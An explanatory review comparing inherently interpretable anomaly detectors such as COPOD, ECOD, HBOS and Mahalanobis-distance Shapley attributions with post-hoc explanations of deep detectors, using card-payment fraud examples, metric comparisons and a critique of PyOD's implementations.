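# Interpretable anomaly detectors and post-hoc explanations of deep ones: accuracy and trustworthiness compared

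## Anomaly scores and two ways to explain them

Anomaly detection finds records that deviate enough from the rest of a dataset to need explaining. These records are called anomalies or outliers. Banks use anomaly detection on card payments, hospitals on patient data, and engineers on sensor readings from spacecraft. Most detectors give each record an anomaly score, which is higher for more anomalous records. The operator sets a threshold, and each record that scores above it becomes an alert.

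Suppose a bank's detector gives a card payment a score of 0.97, above the threshold of 0.95. An investigator must block the card, phone the customer or let the payment pass, and the score is little help in choosing. The investigator needs to know which part of the payment is unusual, how far it is from normal behaviour, and whether that kind of deviation is associated with theft or with a holiday. *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection* (2025), a study of instant-payment systems, describes how explanations help operators judge how critical an alert is, tire less of false alarms and take the right corrective action.

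An inherently interpretable detector computes its anomaly score simply enough that a person can follow the computation and see the reason for the score. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to explain the scores of a detector too complex to follow directly. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy interpretable detectors lose and how much to trust post-hoc explanations.

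### Measuring detection

Researchers need test data with labeled anomalies to measure accuracy. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking. Precision is the share of alerts that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of all anomalies that the alerts catch. If Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall when the k highest-scoring records become alerts, then

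AP = Σₖ Pₖ · (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁)

so each anomaly contributes the precision at the point in the list where it turns up.

The two measures can differ widely, as an example with 10,000 payments, ten of them fraudulent, shows. Detector A ranks 90 honest payments first, then all ten frauds, then everything else. Detector B ranks nine frauds first, then 900 honest payments, then the tenth fraud, then everything else. Each detector puts 900 of the 99,900 fraud-honest pairs in the wrong order, so both have the same ROC-AUC.

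| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Average precision | 0.057 | 0.901 |
| Frauds among the top 50 | 0 | 9 |
| Frauds among the top 100 | 10 | 9 |

A team with time to check fifty payments a day finds nothing with detector A, despite its near-perfect ROC-AUC. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) explains that ROC-AUC depends on the fraction of normal records that are falsely flagged, which can be small even when there are many false alarms, because normal records are so plentiful.

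Choosing a detector by average precision alone can also be a mistake. In the last row of the table, a team that can check a hundred payments does better with detector A, although A's average precision is a sixteenth of B's. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common belief that average precision is simply the better measure when anomalies are rare. They prove that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours raises ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, whereas it raises average precision more near the top. The choice between the two measures should therefore depend on how people use the ranking.

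The average precision of random guessing also varies between datasets, because it roughly equals the share of anomalies in the test data. For the payments above, that share is 0.001. Hermary and colleagues found that random scores reach an average precision of 0.90 on a common image benchmark that treats nine of ten classes as anomalies.

Results also depend on the training data. In inlier-only training, a detector learns from records that someone has verified as normal. In contaminated training, it learns from unlabelled data that contains some anomalies, such as last year's payments, including undetected fraud. If one type of fraud is common enough in those payments, the detector may learn to treat it as normal. A detector's results under one kind of training are therefore poor evidence of how it would perform under the other. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, points out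 that a model trained only on normal records has no examples of anomalies on which to base an explanation.

### Readable detectors and separate explanations

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantiles, one of the simplest readable detectors. It counts the features of a record that lie below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data, then divides by the total number of features. If a payment has eight features and only its amount and its distance from the customer's home are extreme, it scores 2/8, or 0.25, and those two features fully explain the score. COPOD, a more refined detector, also adds up one term per feature.

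An autoencoder, by contrast, is a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it, and its anomaly score is the reconstruction error. Analysts can see which features it reconstructed badly, but not how the network's many weights produced that error. They often apply a second method, such as Shapley values, which divide the score among the features.

Both routes can produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the score. For the payment above, Quantiles gives 0.125 to the amount, 0.125 to the distance and nothing to the other six features. An investigator could receive a bar chart for an autoencoder that looks the same as one for Quantiles. However, the Quantiles shares come directly from the detector's calculation of the score, while the autoencoder's come from a second procedure with its own assumptions.

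*A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) sorts more than 150 publications by the stage at which explanation enters the process. Pre-model techniques select or build understandable features before detection starts. In-model techniques are detectors whose workings people can understand. Post-model techniques explain a finished detector, or an anomaly that an expert has supplied. The survey covers post-model techniques for deep networks separately. It counts detectors based on statistical distributions as intrinsically explainable, which makes COPOD an in-model technique. Explaining an autoencoder with Shapley values is a post-model technique for deep networks.

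The survey's other five criteria are whether an explanation covers one record or the whole detector, whether the technique works for any detector or only one type, whether it refers to features or to example records, how it generates the explanation, and what data it accepts. Li and colleagues attach a condition to the in-model label, because people can't make sense of a very deep decision tree or a very long rule, however transparent its form.

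### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

Li and colleagues also use credit card fraud to show how three definitions of an anomaly can operate at once. The bank wants to catch people who obtain goods or money unethically. Its detector flags payments that are higher than any before and payments at new locations. The explanation method then gives the midnight timing of a payment as the reason it is anomalous.

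Detection error is the gap between what the bank wants to catch and what the detector catches, and ROC-AUC and average precision measure it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the detector computed. Plausibility is how closely the explanation matches what a person thinks is wrong with the record, or what is known to be wrong with it.

The midnight explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An investigator may well find the hour suspicious, but the detector never used it. Something similar happens with real methods. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring results for untrained models.

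Suppose, for the reverse case, that a thief buys four phones in ten minutes with a stolen card. The detector flags the payment, but only because the shop's terminal runs a new software version that was absent from the training data, so the alert is correct by luck. An attribution that assigns the whole score to the version number is faithful, but the investigator will find it absurd. Li and colleagues call it Clever Hans when a detector identifies true anomalies through spurious patterns. The faithful explanation exposes this fault, which a more plausible one pointing to the four phones would have hidden.

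Faithfulness is not enough either. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the example of a perfectly faithful but useless explanation that merely repeats the model's output.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the record changes slightly or when an analyst repeats the procedure with other reasonable settings. It matters because an investigator may otherwise see different reasons for two nearly identical payments. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right, since a method that always gave the payment amount as the reason would be perfectly stable.

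### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2019. The paper is about prediction in general rather than anomaly detection.

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model, meant to replicate most of the behaviour of the first.
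2. If it replicated the first model completely, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.
3. An explanation that people use alongside the original must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
4. Users cannot tell which inputs those are. If explanation and model agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
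5. On structured data with meaningful features, a readable model is often just as accurate.

She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. She adds that an explanation model could match every prediction of the original and still explain it wrongly, because two models can reach the same predictions from different features. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation model could make the same predictions from race and give a defendant a false reason.

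Rudin supports the fifth premise with cases. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and repairing the data brought larger gains. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes more than 130 factors, had error rates similar to those of a three-rule list based on age, sex and past offences. She conjectures that such results may be common because finite data often leave many different models almost equally accurate. She calls this collection of models the Rashomon set, and if it is large, it probably includes a readable one. She limits the claim of equal accuracy mainly to structured data, since the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound.

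### Replies

The first premise describes surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complex one, but Shapley values do not imitate the detector. They explain a single score, and they can be exact and still leave almost everything else about the detector unknown. The better criticism of attributions is that they are incomplete, which Günther and colleagues have made precise. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other records that the prediction alone had left possible. They prove that exact Shapley values are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, and informative once the depth has a known limit.

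Their negative result also holds for additive models, which sum one curve per feature, if the curves are trees of unlimited depth. Someone who receives only the attribution for one record is therefore not protected by the model being additive. The advantage of a readable additive detector is that its user can inspect the curves directly. Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, but object when people draw firm conclusions from them in high-risk settings.

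Other critics of Rudin defend incomplete explanations on the basis of their effects. Hatherley and fellow philosophers point out that human experts also give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgements. They cite a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they saw heat maps of the image regions that influenced the AI's output. They also acknowledge experiments in which explanations worsened the joint performance of people and AI, so the benefit has to be shown for each use. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise favours validating such methods systematically over abandoning them.

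One can also object to the fifth premise because the readable model may be too simple for the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose performance where many features act in combination, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data. Röchner and colleagues tested Quantiles against four other detectors on ADBench, a large collection of benchmark datasets, with inlier-only training. Quantiles ranked second, with no statistically significant difference from the others, two of which were recent deep methods. Yet it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. It gives such a point a score of zero because the value on each feature is unremarkable and only the combination is abnormal.

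### Why anomaly detection is a harder test

Rudin's cases come from problems with known outcomes, which make it possible to check whether the simple model predicts as well as the complex one. A bank with unlabelled payments cannot run that check. It also cannot tell which detectors belong to the Rashomon set, because membership depends on measured accuracy. Röchner and colleagues note that the standard ways of choosing a model's settings need labels too. A team may therefore choose between a readable detector and a deep one without ever learning whether the deep one is more accurate.

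The second difficulty is that "anomalous" has no single meaning. One detector flags records far from their nearest neighbours, another flags records in regions of low local density, and a third flags records that random splits of the data isolate quickly. Li and colleagues conclude that no universal definition exists, since the true one depends on the application. Two detectors can therefore give different results for the same payment, each correct by its own definition, and faithful explanations of those results will also differ. When an investigator rejects an explanation, it is hard to tell without labels whether the fault lies in the explanation method, the detector, or a definition of "anomalous" that differs from the bank's.

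## COPOD and ECOD: scores added up feature by feature

COPOD and ECOD are readable detectors for tabular data that extend the idea behind Quantiles, which counts how many of a record's values are extreme. They also measure how extreme each value is, using the share of the data that lies at least as far out, and add up the results. Neither has settings that affect the score, which suits a bank that has no labels for tuning.

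*COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents its outlier detector as copula-based. (This is a different group from Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, who wrote the survey of explainable anomaly detection.) *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team, gives a simpler justification for the same scoring rule, working directly from the distribution of each feature without copulas.

### The scoring rule

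Both detectors first compute two tail probabilities for each feature j of a record. The left tail probability, Lⱼ, is the share of records whose value is the same or lower, and the right tail probability, Rⱼ, is the share whose value is the same or higher. A very low value has a small Lⱼ, and a very high value has a small Rⱼ. Counting records this way gives the feature's empirical distribution without assuming anything about its shape.

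The detector then takes the negative natural logarithm of each share, so smaller shares give larger numbers. A share of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.01 becomes 4.61 and 0.002 becomes 6.21. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the shares, but keeps the result manageable, because a product of many shares soon shrinks towards zero.

For each feature, one tail may matter more than the other. Both detectors choose it by skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is:

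γⱼ = average of (x − mean)³ / (standard deviation)³

Payment amounts have positive skewness, because most are small and a few are very large, so the long tail is on the right. The detector uses Lⱼ for features with negative skewness and Rⱼ for the rest. Calling the chosen share Wⱼ, it computes three sums over all features and keeps the largest:

S_left = −Σⱼ ln Lⱼ

S_right = −Σⱼ ln Rⱼ

S_skew = −Σⱼ ln Wⱼ

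Score = max(S_left, S_right, S_skew)

Suppose a card payment is one of 1,000 in a dataset with three right-skewed features. Only two payments, including this one, have an amount at least as large as its own.

| Feature | L | R | −ln L | −ln R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 6.21 |
| Distance from home | 0.701 | 0.300 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Time since last payment | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
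| Sum | | | 1.05 | 8.11 |

All three features are right-skewed, so S_skew equals S_right, and the score is 6.21 + 1.20 + 0.69 = 8.11 (the sum is taken before rounding). The amount contributes about three quarters of the score. An investigator can check the amount's contribution by counting payments in a spreadsheet.

Li, Zhao and colleagues illustrate the need for skewness with artificial data: 180 normal points clustered in the top right corner of a square and 20 anomalies scattered over the whole square. Left tails find the anomalies well and right tails very badly. Averaging the two tails finds about half of them. Skewness picks the left tail on both axes and recovers the good result. The team also compared the options on 30 real datasets:

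| Tails used by COPOD | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0.506 | 0.251 |
| Right only | 0.715 | 0.412 |
| Average of both | 0.782 | 0.477 |
| Skewness-corrected | 0.825 | 0.565 |

Left tails alone do no better than guessing, which suggests that most anomalies in these datasets are unusually high values. Skewness is a sensible guide to which tail to use in such data, but it can select the wrong one. For example, thieves sometimes test a stolen card with a payment of a few cents. Payment amounts are right-skewed, so such a small amount adds almost nothing to S_skew or S_right. Only S_left can detect the payment, and only if its other features are low too.

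The COPOD paper compares the score to a p-value but warns that it is not a probability and only ranks records. One reason for caution is that the score grows with the number of features. For a continuous feature, −ln R averages 1 across the data, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 independent features, S_right therefore averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A payment that is typical except for one value with R = 0.002 scores only about 5 points above the average, so it does not stand out from ordinary payments even though that value is extreme.

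### The Dimensional Outlier Graph

To explain an alert, Li, Zhao and colleagues plot one term per feature in a Dimensional Outlier Graph. The term is the largest of the feature's three negative logarithms. (The printed formula omits the minus signs, but the accompanying threshold, −ln 0.01 = 4.61, shows that they belong there.) Since Wⱼ equals either Lⱼ or Rⱼ, the term is the negative logarithm of the smaller tail probability. The graph also has two reference lines, one at the 99th percentile of each feature's terms across the dataset and the other at the percentile that matches the expected share of normal records.

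Both papers demonstrate the graph on the same sample from a breast-cancer dataset in which malignant samples count as anomalies. Each sample has nine cell features graded from 1 to 10. Sample 70 is malignant, and the detectors flag it correctly. Its scores for uniformity of cell size, single epithelial cell size and mitoses touch the 99th percentile line. The other six stay below the lower line, which sits at about the 65th percentile because 35% of the samples are malignant. The papers conclude that the sample stands out for very uneven cell sizes, large epithelial cells and a tendency to reproduce "via mitosis rather than meiosis".

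The graph directs a physician to three features out of nine, but the published interpretation goes further than the graph supports. The last reason given is mistaken, because it refers to meiosis, which produces eggs and sperm, while the mitoses grade reflects how many cells are dividing. The graph's scale ends at about 3, which corresponds to a tail of 5%, so none of the three features would pass the suggested threshold of 4.61. They can still touch the 99th percentile line because many samples share the same grade. If a tenth of all samples have the top grade for cell size, all of them reach that line. Neither paper includes physicians' judgments of whether the three features were the right ones, so the example shows what the readout looks like but not whether it is plausible.

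In a larger application, *Skewness-Corrected Copula-Based Outlier Detection for High-Frequency Financial Data*, Dudziński (2025) scored 28,624 transactions made in one day in a single instrument on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. The features were price, time of day and log return, which is the change in the logarithm of the price. Dudziński set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores, so the 1,432 alerts are 5% of the transactions by design and are not evidence of accuracy. The twenty highest scores came mainly from extreme log returns, and less from price and time.

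Recorded prices among those transactions ranged from 4.60 to more than 60,000, against a median of 5,458.61. A range that wide within a day suggests faulty records at least as much as market events, and Dudziński allows for both. An analyst can see from the feature terms that the log return needs checking, but not whether a crash or a typing error caused the anomaly.

### How dependence drops out

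A copula is a function that joins the distributions of single features into a joint distribution. It holds all the information about how the features depend on each other. Sklar's theorem guarantees that one exists for any joint distribution F:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

Here F₁ to F_d are the distributions of the single features and C is the copula. COPOD starts by estimating C from the data. For a record with left tails u₁ to u_d, the empirical copula is the share of records at or below it on every feature. Computed that way, the copula would reflect that large payments usually come with large fees, or that a foreign currency usually comes with a foreign shop.

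In its ninth equation, however, the COPOD paper replaces that joint share with a product of separate shares:

Ĉ(u₁, …, u_d) ≈ u₁ × u₂ × … × u_d

The paper presents this as a way to avoid very small numbers, but it changes what the detector measures. The share of payments that are low on two features equals the product of the two separate shares only if the features are independent. If a tenth of payments have a low amount, a tenth have a low fee, and they are the same payments, the joint share is 0.1 but the product is 0.01. The product on the right of the equation is a copula, and *A Copula Statistic for Measuring Nonlinear Multivariate Dependence* (2016) states that two variables are independent if and only if their copula is this one. COPOD's score therefore does not account for dependence between features, although the method starts from copulas, which describe dependence.

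ECOD has the same limitation, which Li, Zhao and colleagues state openly. They call independence a strong structural assumption and make it because estimates of a joint distribution converge more slowly as the number of features grows. Dudziński also states plainly that COPOD approximates the joint distribution by the product copula.

The assumption produces two kinds of error. Suppose a bank's fee always rises with the amount, and both features are right-skewed. A payment whose amount is in the top 30% but whose fee is in the bottom 30% should be impossible, yet it scores only about 1.20 + 0.36 = 1.56. An ordinary payment with both amount and fee at the edge of the top 30% scores 1.20 + 1.20 = 2.41, so it ranks as more anomalous than the impossible one.

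The second error is double counting. If the dataset lists each amount in both euros and dollars, a payment with a right-tail probability of 0.002 receives 12.43 points for one fact. The graph then shows two tall bars, which an investigator could mistake for two separate reasons for suspicion. Removing redundant features before training would help, but features that overlap only partly are harder to handle.

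### The histogram alternative

HBOS, an older detector, also assumes that features are independent, but it measures rarity with histograms. *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)* (Goldstein and Dengel, 2012) introduced it as a fast method that gives up some precision by treating features separately. It builds one histogram per feature and scores values in sparse bins as more anomalous (documentation of dtaianomaly's *HistogramBasedOutlierScore*). HBOS adds up the logarithms of the inverse bin heights, so its score also splits exactly into one term per feature.

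The difference matters when a feature has more than one peak. Suppose a shop sells coffee for about 5 euros and coffee machines for about 500, in equal numbers, and nothing in between. A payment of 80 euros is very unusual, but half of all payments are below it and half are above. COPOD and ECOD therefore give its amount a term of only 0.69, the lowest possible value for the graph, whereas HBOS gives it a high score because its bin is almost empty. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in the ECOD paper that their method does not suit distributions with several peaks.

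HBOS has the drawback that someone must choose its bins. Wide bins can give an extreme value the same term as a moderately high one, while narrow bins make chance gaps in the data look like anomalies. ECOD avoids this choice. In the ECOD paper's experiments, its mean ROC-AUC was 0.825, against 0.797 for HBOS, although HBOS did clearly better on some datasets, such as one of handwritten digits (0.873 against 0.733). Neither method can find an anomaly whose feature values are unusual only in combination. To address this, Islam's *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* adds two-dimensional histograms for pairs of features.

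### When the graph and the score disagree

The published rule adds up the terms across features and then takes the largest of three sums, so the score is not fully additive. The graph takes the larger tail term separately for each feature, so its terms add up to at least the score, and often to more.

Suppose a payment has two right-skewed features, the amount, with a right-tail probability of 0.002, and the time since the last payment, with a left-tail probability of 0.002. S_left comes almost entirely from the short time, while S_right and S_skew come almost entirely from the amount. All three sums are about 6.22, so that is the score. However, the graph shows 6.21 for each feature, 12.43 in total.

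The graph's bars can also move in the opposite direction from the score. If the time since the last payment were at the median, the score would be 6.21 + 0.69 = 6.91. As the time drops to an extremely low value, its bar rises from 0.69 to 6.21, but the score falls from 6.91 to 6.22. An investigator reading the graph would conclude that the short interval had made the payment more suspicious, although under the published rule it made the payment less suspicious. By the definition of faithfulness used for post-hoc explanations, this graph is unfaithful, even though it comes from an inherently interpretable detector.

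COPOD and ECOD use only three sums because d features allow 2ᵈ combinations of tails, which the ECOD paper describes as impractical to try in full. But the largest of those 2ᵈ sums is the sum of each feature's larger term, so finding it takes only d comparisons. That sum would be exactly additive and would match the graph.

### What the software computes

Most people would run these detectors through PyOD, a Python library whose third version includes more than 60 detectors, including both of these. Its code does not follow the published rule for either. For each feature, the COPOD module (Li and Zhao, *Source code for pyod.models.copod*) takes the larger of the term for the tail chosen by skewness and the average of the left and right terms, then adds up the results. The ECOD module (Li and Zhao, *Unsupervised Outlier Detection Using Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions (ECOD)*) adds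 up the larger of the left and right terms for each feature.

The differences can change the order of records. The table compares payments with two right-skewed features, each at 0.002 in one tail.

| Position of the two values | Published score | PyOD's COPOD | PyOD's ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the right tail | 12.43 | 12.43 | 12.43 |
| One right, one left | 6.22 | 9.32 | 12.43 |
| Both in the left tail | 12.43 | 6.22 | 12.43 |

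The published rule ranks two very low values far above a mix of high and low. PyOD's COPOD reverses that order, and its ECOD scores all three cases alike. The published rule and both modules give a score of 8.11 for the earlier payment with the high amount, so a user who tried only such examples would not notice the difference.

Hellsice (2024), a student using PyOD for a thesis, reported the mismatch in *ECOD and COPOD decision functions switched* and asked whether someone had swapped the two modules by accident. A PyOD contributor agreed there seemed to be a mix-up. However, swapping them back would not restore the published rule, because both modules choose tails before adding the scores, while the papers' algorithm adds the scores first.

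For interpretability, the code improves on the papers. Its scores are exactly additive, and its version of the Dimensional Outlier Graph plots the terms it adds. In the mixed case, COPOD's score of 9.32 is 6.21 for the amount plus 3.11 for the time. But an investigator can't read rarity directly off the bars. The bar for the value in the less favoured tail is half as high, although both values are equally rare. Someone who converted 3.11 back into a share would get about 4.5%, when the true figure is 0.2%. PyOD's ECOD does not have this problem.

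When a user scores new records, both modules append them to the training data and recalculate every tail share and skewness. Zhao's *Source code for pyod.utils.stat_models* computes each share from a value's rank among the rows the function receives. Each record counts itself, so no share can be zero and the logarithm always exists. However, a record's score then depends on the other records in its batch.

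The effect can be large. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 payments, and a new one exceeds them all. If it is scored alone, its right tail share is 1/1,001, and its amount contributes 6.91 to its score. If it is scored with nine even larger payments, its share is 10/1,010, and the amount contributes only 4.62. Large fraudulent payments scored together would thus make one another look less anomalous, and PyOD's alert threshold would not adjust, because the library sets it from the training scores. New records can also change the sign of a feature's skewness if the skewness was close to zero, which switches the favoured tail for every record.

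This is a failure of stability, because an investigator who later rescored a payment on its own could see a different score with different reasons. The problem isn't inherent in the method. A team could keep the training data fixed and compare each new record with it separately, but would then have to handle values outside the training range.

Investigators also need explanations mostly for new records, but PyOD's graphing function handles only training records because it looks up each record's label in the list of training labels. In a PyOD issue that is still open, *ECOD and COPOD `explain_outlier` on new data?* (2022), a user asked for the graph, or at least the score for each feature, for records outside the training data. A programmer can retrieve these feature scores because the code keeps them in memory after scoring.

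### The original experiments

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested COPOD in 2020 against nine other detectors on 30 public datasets. They trained on 60% of each dataset, anomalies included, tested on the remaining 40%, and averaged ten runs. COPOD had the highest mean ROC-AUC, 0.825, ahead of Isolation Forest, which isolates records through random splits of the data, at 0.809. COPOD also led in average precision, 0.565 to 0.538.

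The ECOD paper compared ECOD with eleven competitors on the same 30 datasets and reported a mean ROC-AUC of 0.825 and a mean average precision of 0.565 for ECOD. It gives the lead over Isolation Forest as 2% in ROC-AUC and 5% in average precision, while the COPOD paper gave 1.5% and 2.7%. The gaps are the same, but the ECOD paper expresses them as ratios and the COPOD paper as differences in percentage points. On all 30 datasets, ECOD's ROC-AUC equals COPOD's after rounding, so ECOD's results do not independently confirm COPOD's.

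Identical results make sense if both papers ran the same rule. PyOD's current modules use two different rules, so at least one module probably differs from the code that produced the published results. Those results may therefore not describe the detector that readers get when they install the library.

The 30 datasets also provide less evidence than 30 distinct ones would, because several, including Pima, Shuttle and Ionosphere, appear twice in different versions. In some, the "anomalies" are not rare. They make up 44% of a heart-disease dataset and 46% of one version of a dataset on irregular heartbeats. The lead over Isolation Forest is modest, too. The results showed that a very simple, readable detector could match the standard methods of 2020, but the comparisons included no deep networks. Larger benchmarks have since tested both detectors.

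Speed is a clearer advantage. ECOD took an average of 0.23 seconds per dataset, third-fastest after HBOS and LODA, both histogram-based detectors. It processed a million records with 10,000 features in about 90 minutes on an ordinary laptop. It ranks each feature separately, so the work is easy to divide among processors.

Li, Zhao and colleagues examined two datasets on which ECOD did not come first. On Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, ECOD ranked ninth of twelve detectors with a ROC-AUC of 0.831, while a detector that measures distance to the nearest neighbours reached 0.927. On Speech, which has 400 features, ECOD scored 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers attribute both results to anomalies that lie among normal records and not in the tails of any feature.

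The Ionosphere result fits that explanation well, since a detector that uses all features jointly did much better. Speech is weaker evidence because ECOD ranked second there and nearly every method did poorly, with the best reaching only 0.627. The paper also presents, as further evidence, two-dimensional maps that compress all the features, but a point in the middle of such a map can still be extreme on a single feature. Counting how many anomalies fall in the tails of each feature would have been a more direct test.

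The ECOD paper argues that an anomaly is unlikely to resemble normal records on every feature, which would explain why ECOD works on most datasets. This argument fails when an anomaly shows only in how features relate to each other. *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas* (2026) includes a case in which normal and anomalous records overlap almost completely on every pair of variables and differ only in how the variables depend on each other. The ECOD paper suggests using vine copulas, which build a joint distribution out of pairs of features, to find groups of strongly correlated features, then estimating a joint distribution only within those groups. According to the paper, this would probably bring back settings to tune.

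## Probabilistic detectors that model how features depend on each other

Suppose a bank rescales each payment's amount and fee so that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Payment A has an amount and fee of (1.5, 1.5), and payment B has (1.5, −1.5). Each value alone is only mildly unusual, since about 7% of payments lie at least that far out on the same side. Payment A is ordinary because large payments usually have large fees, but payment B's combination of a large amount and a small fee almost never occurs.

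ECOD treats the features as independent, so it can wrongly rank payment A above payment B. If both features have positive skewness in the sample, its published rule gives A a score of 5.4 and B a score of 2.8. To rank B higher, a detector has to model how the features depend on each other.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record lies from the mean, allowing for the way features vary together. For a record x, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, its square is

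MD²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For the two features above, the formula becomes

MD² = (x₁² − 1.8·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

The product x₁x₂ is positive for A, which reduces A's squared distance to 2.4, and negative for B, which raises B's to 45. In normally distributed data, about 31% of payments lie further out than A, but only about one in six billion lies further out than B. A common threshold is the 97.5th percentile of the squared distances expected in such data, which is 7.4 for two features, so only B triggers an alert.

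When the training data contains anomalies, they can distort the estimated mean and covariance and so go undetected. Statisticians therefore often use robust estimates, such as those computed from the most tightly packed subset of the records.

### Splitting the distance among features

In *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) use Shapley values to divide an observation's Mahalanobis distance among its features. The distance alone does not show an investigator which feature to check. A feature's Shapley value here is the average change in the distance when that feature switches from its mean to its actual value, taken over all orders in which the features can be switched.

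For payment B, both features start at 0, where the distance is zero. Switching the amount to 1.5 raises the squared distance to 11.8, and then switching the fee to −1.5 adds 33.2. In the opposite order, the fee adds 11.8 and the amount adds 33.2. Each feature adds 22.5 on average, and the two averages sum to the full squared distance of 45.

The number of orders grows explosively with the number of features, but Mayrhofer and Filzmoser proved that the average has a simple form. If ωₖⱼ are the entries of Σ⁻¹, the share of feature k is

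φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) · Σⱼ ωₖⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

where the sum runs over all features j. The reason is that the squared distance is a sum of terms that each involve one feature or two. A term with one feature belongs entirely to that feature. A term with two features appears only when the second of them switches on, and each is second in half of the orders, so each gets half. The split is exact and costs little more than computing the distance itself. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) builds on it to explain records that are whole tables of numbers.

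The sum in the formula equals the gap between the feature's value and a linear prediction from the other features, divided by the variance of the prediction errors. For payment B, the amount predicted from the fee is 0.9 × −1.5 = −1.35. The actual amount is 2.85 higher, and dividing this gap by the error variance of 0.19 gives 15. Multiplying by the amount's own deviation of 1.5 gives 22.5.

A feature therefore gets a large share only if it is far from both its mean and the value the other features predict. If it is exactly at its mean, its share is always zero. Suppose an amount is three standard deviations above the mean but the fee is average. The squared distance is 47.4, and the amount gets all of it. The fee gets none, even though the amount predicts a fee 2.7 standard deviations above average, so an investigator who follows the explanation could miss that someone had tampered with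 the fee.

### When the fault lies in the pair

Changing either the amount or the fee to match the other would make payment B ordinary, so the equal shares don't mean that both values are wrong, and the two numbers don't show which one is. Two uncorrelated features that are each 4.7 standard deviations from the mean would produce the same bar chart, with 22.5 each, but in that case both values would be extreme.

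Mayrhofer and Filzmoser distinguish them with a second set of scores, for pairs of features. The amount alone would produce a squared distance of 11.8, and so would the fee alone, so the remaining 45 − 11.8 − 11.8 ≈ 21.3 arises only from the combination. They enter this figure twice in their matrix of scores, once for amount with fee and once for fee with amount, and reduce the single-feature entries to keep the total at 45. The pair then accounts for 42.6 of the 45. Counting the combination only once would give the pair 21.3 and each feature 11.8. The division is thus a convention, but either way the pair term is large for B and would be zero for the two uncorrelated features.

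With more features, the other values can help show which one is out of line, but the explanation depends on the baseline. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give an example with five features, all with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.9. They explain the same record first relative to the mean and then relative to values predicted from the features that seem regular.

| Feature | Value | Share relative to the mean | Share relative to predicted values |
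|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 34.89 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −5.07 | 7.07 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 9.87 | −0.86 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 15.26 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 24.84 | 4.88 |

The first method flags features 3, 4 and 5 because they are far from the mean. The second flags features 1 and 2 because both should be about 2.2 given the other three. The two sets do not overlap, although both splits are exact. The negative share for feature 2 means that moving that feature back to the mean would, on average, make the record more anomalous.

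Mayrhofer and Filzmoser compared how well the two methods find faulty values by corrupting known values in simulated data. In one test, the corrupted values were unusual mainly in combination, and the features had a mixture of high and low correlations. Of the values flagged by the method based on predicted values, 92% were corrupted, compared with 55% for the method based on the mean. Both methods found only about 55% of the corrupted values. With low correlations, the method based on the mean did slightly better overall.

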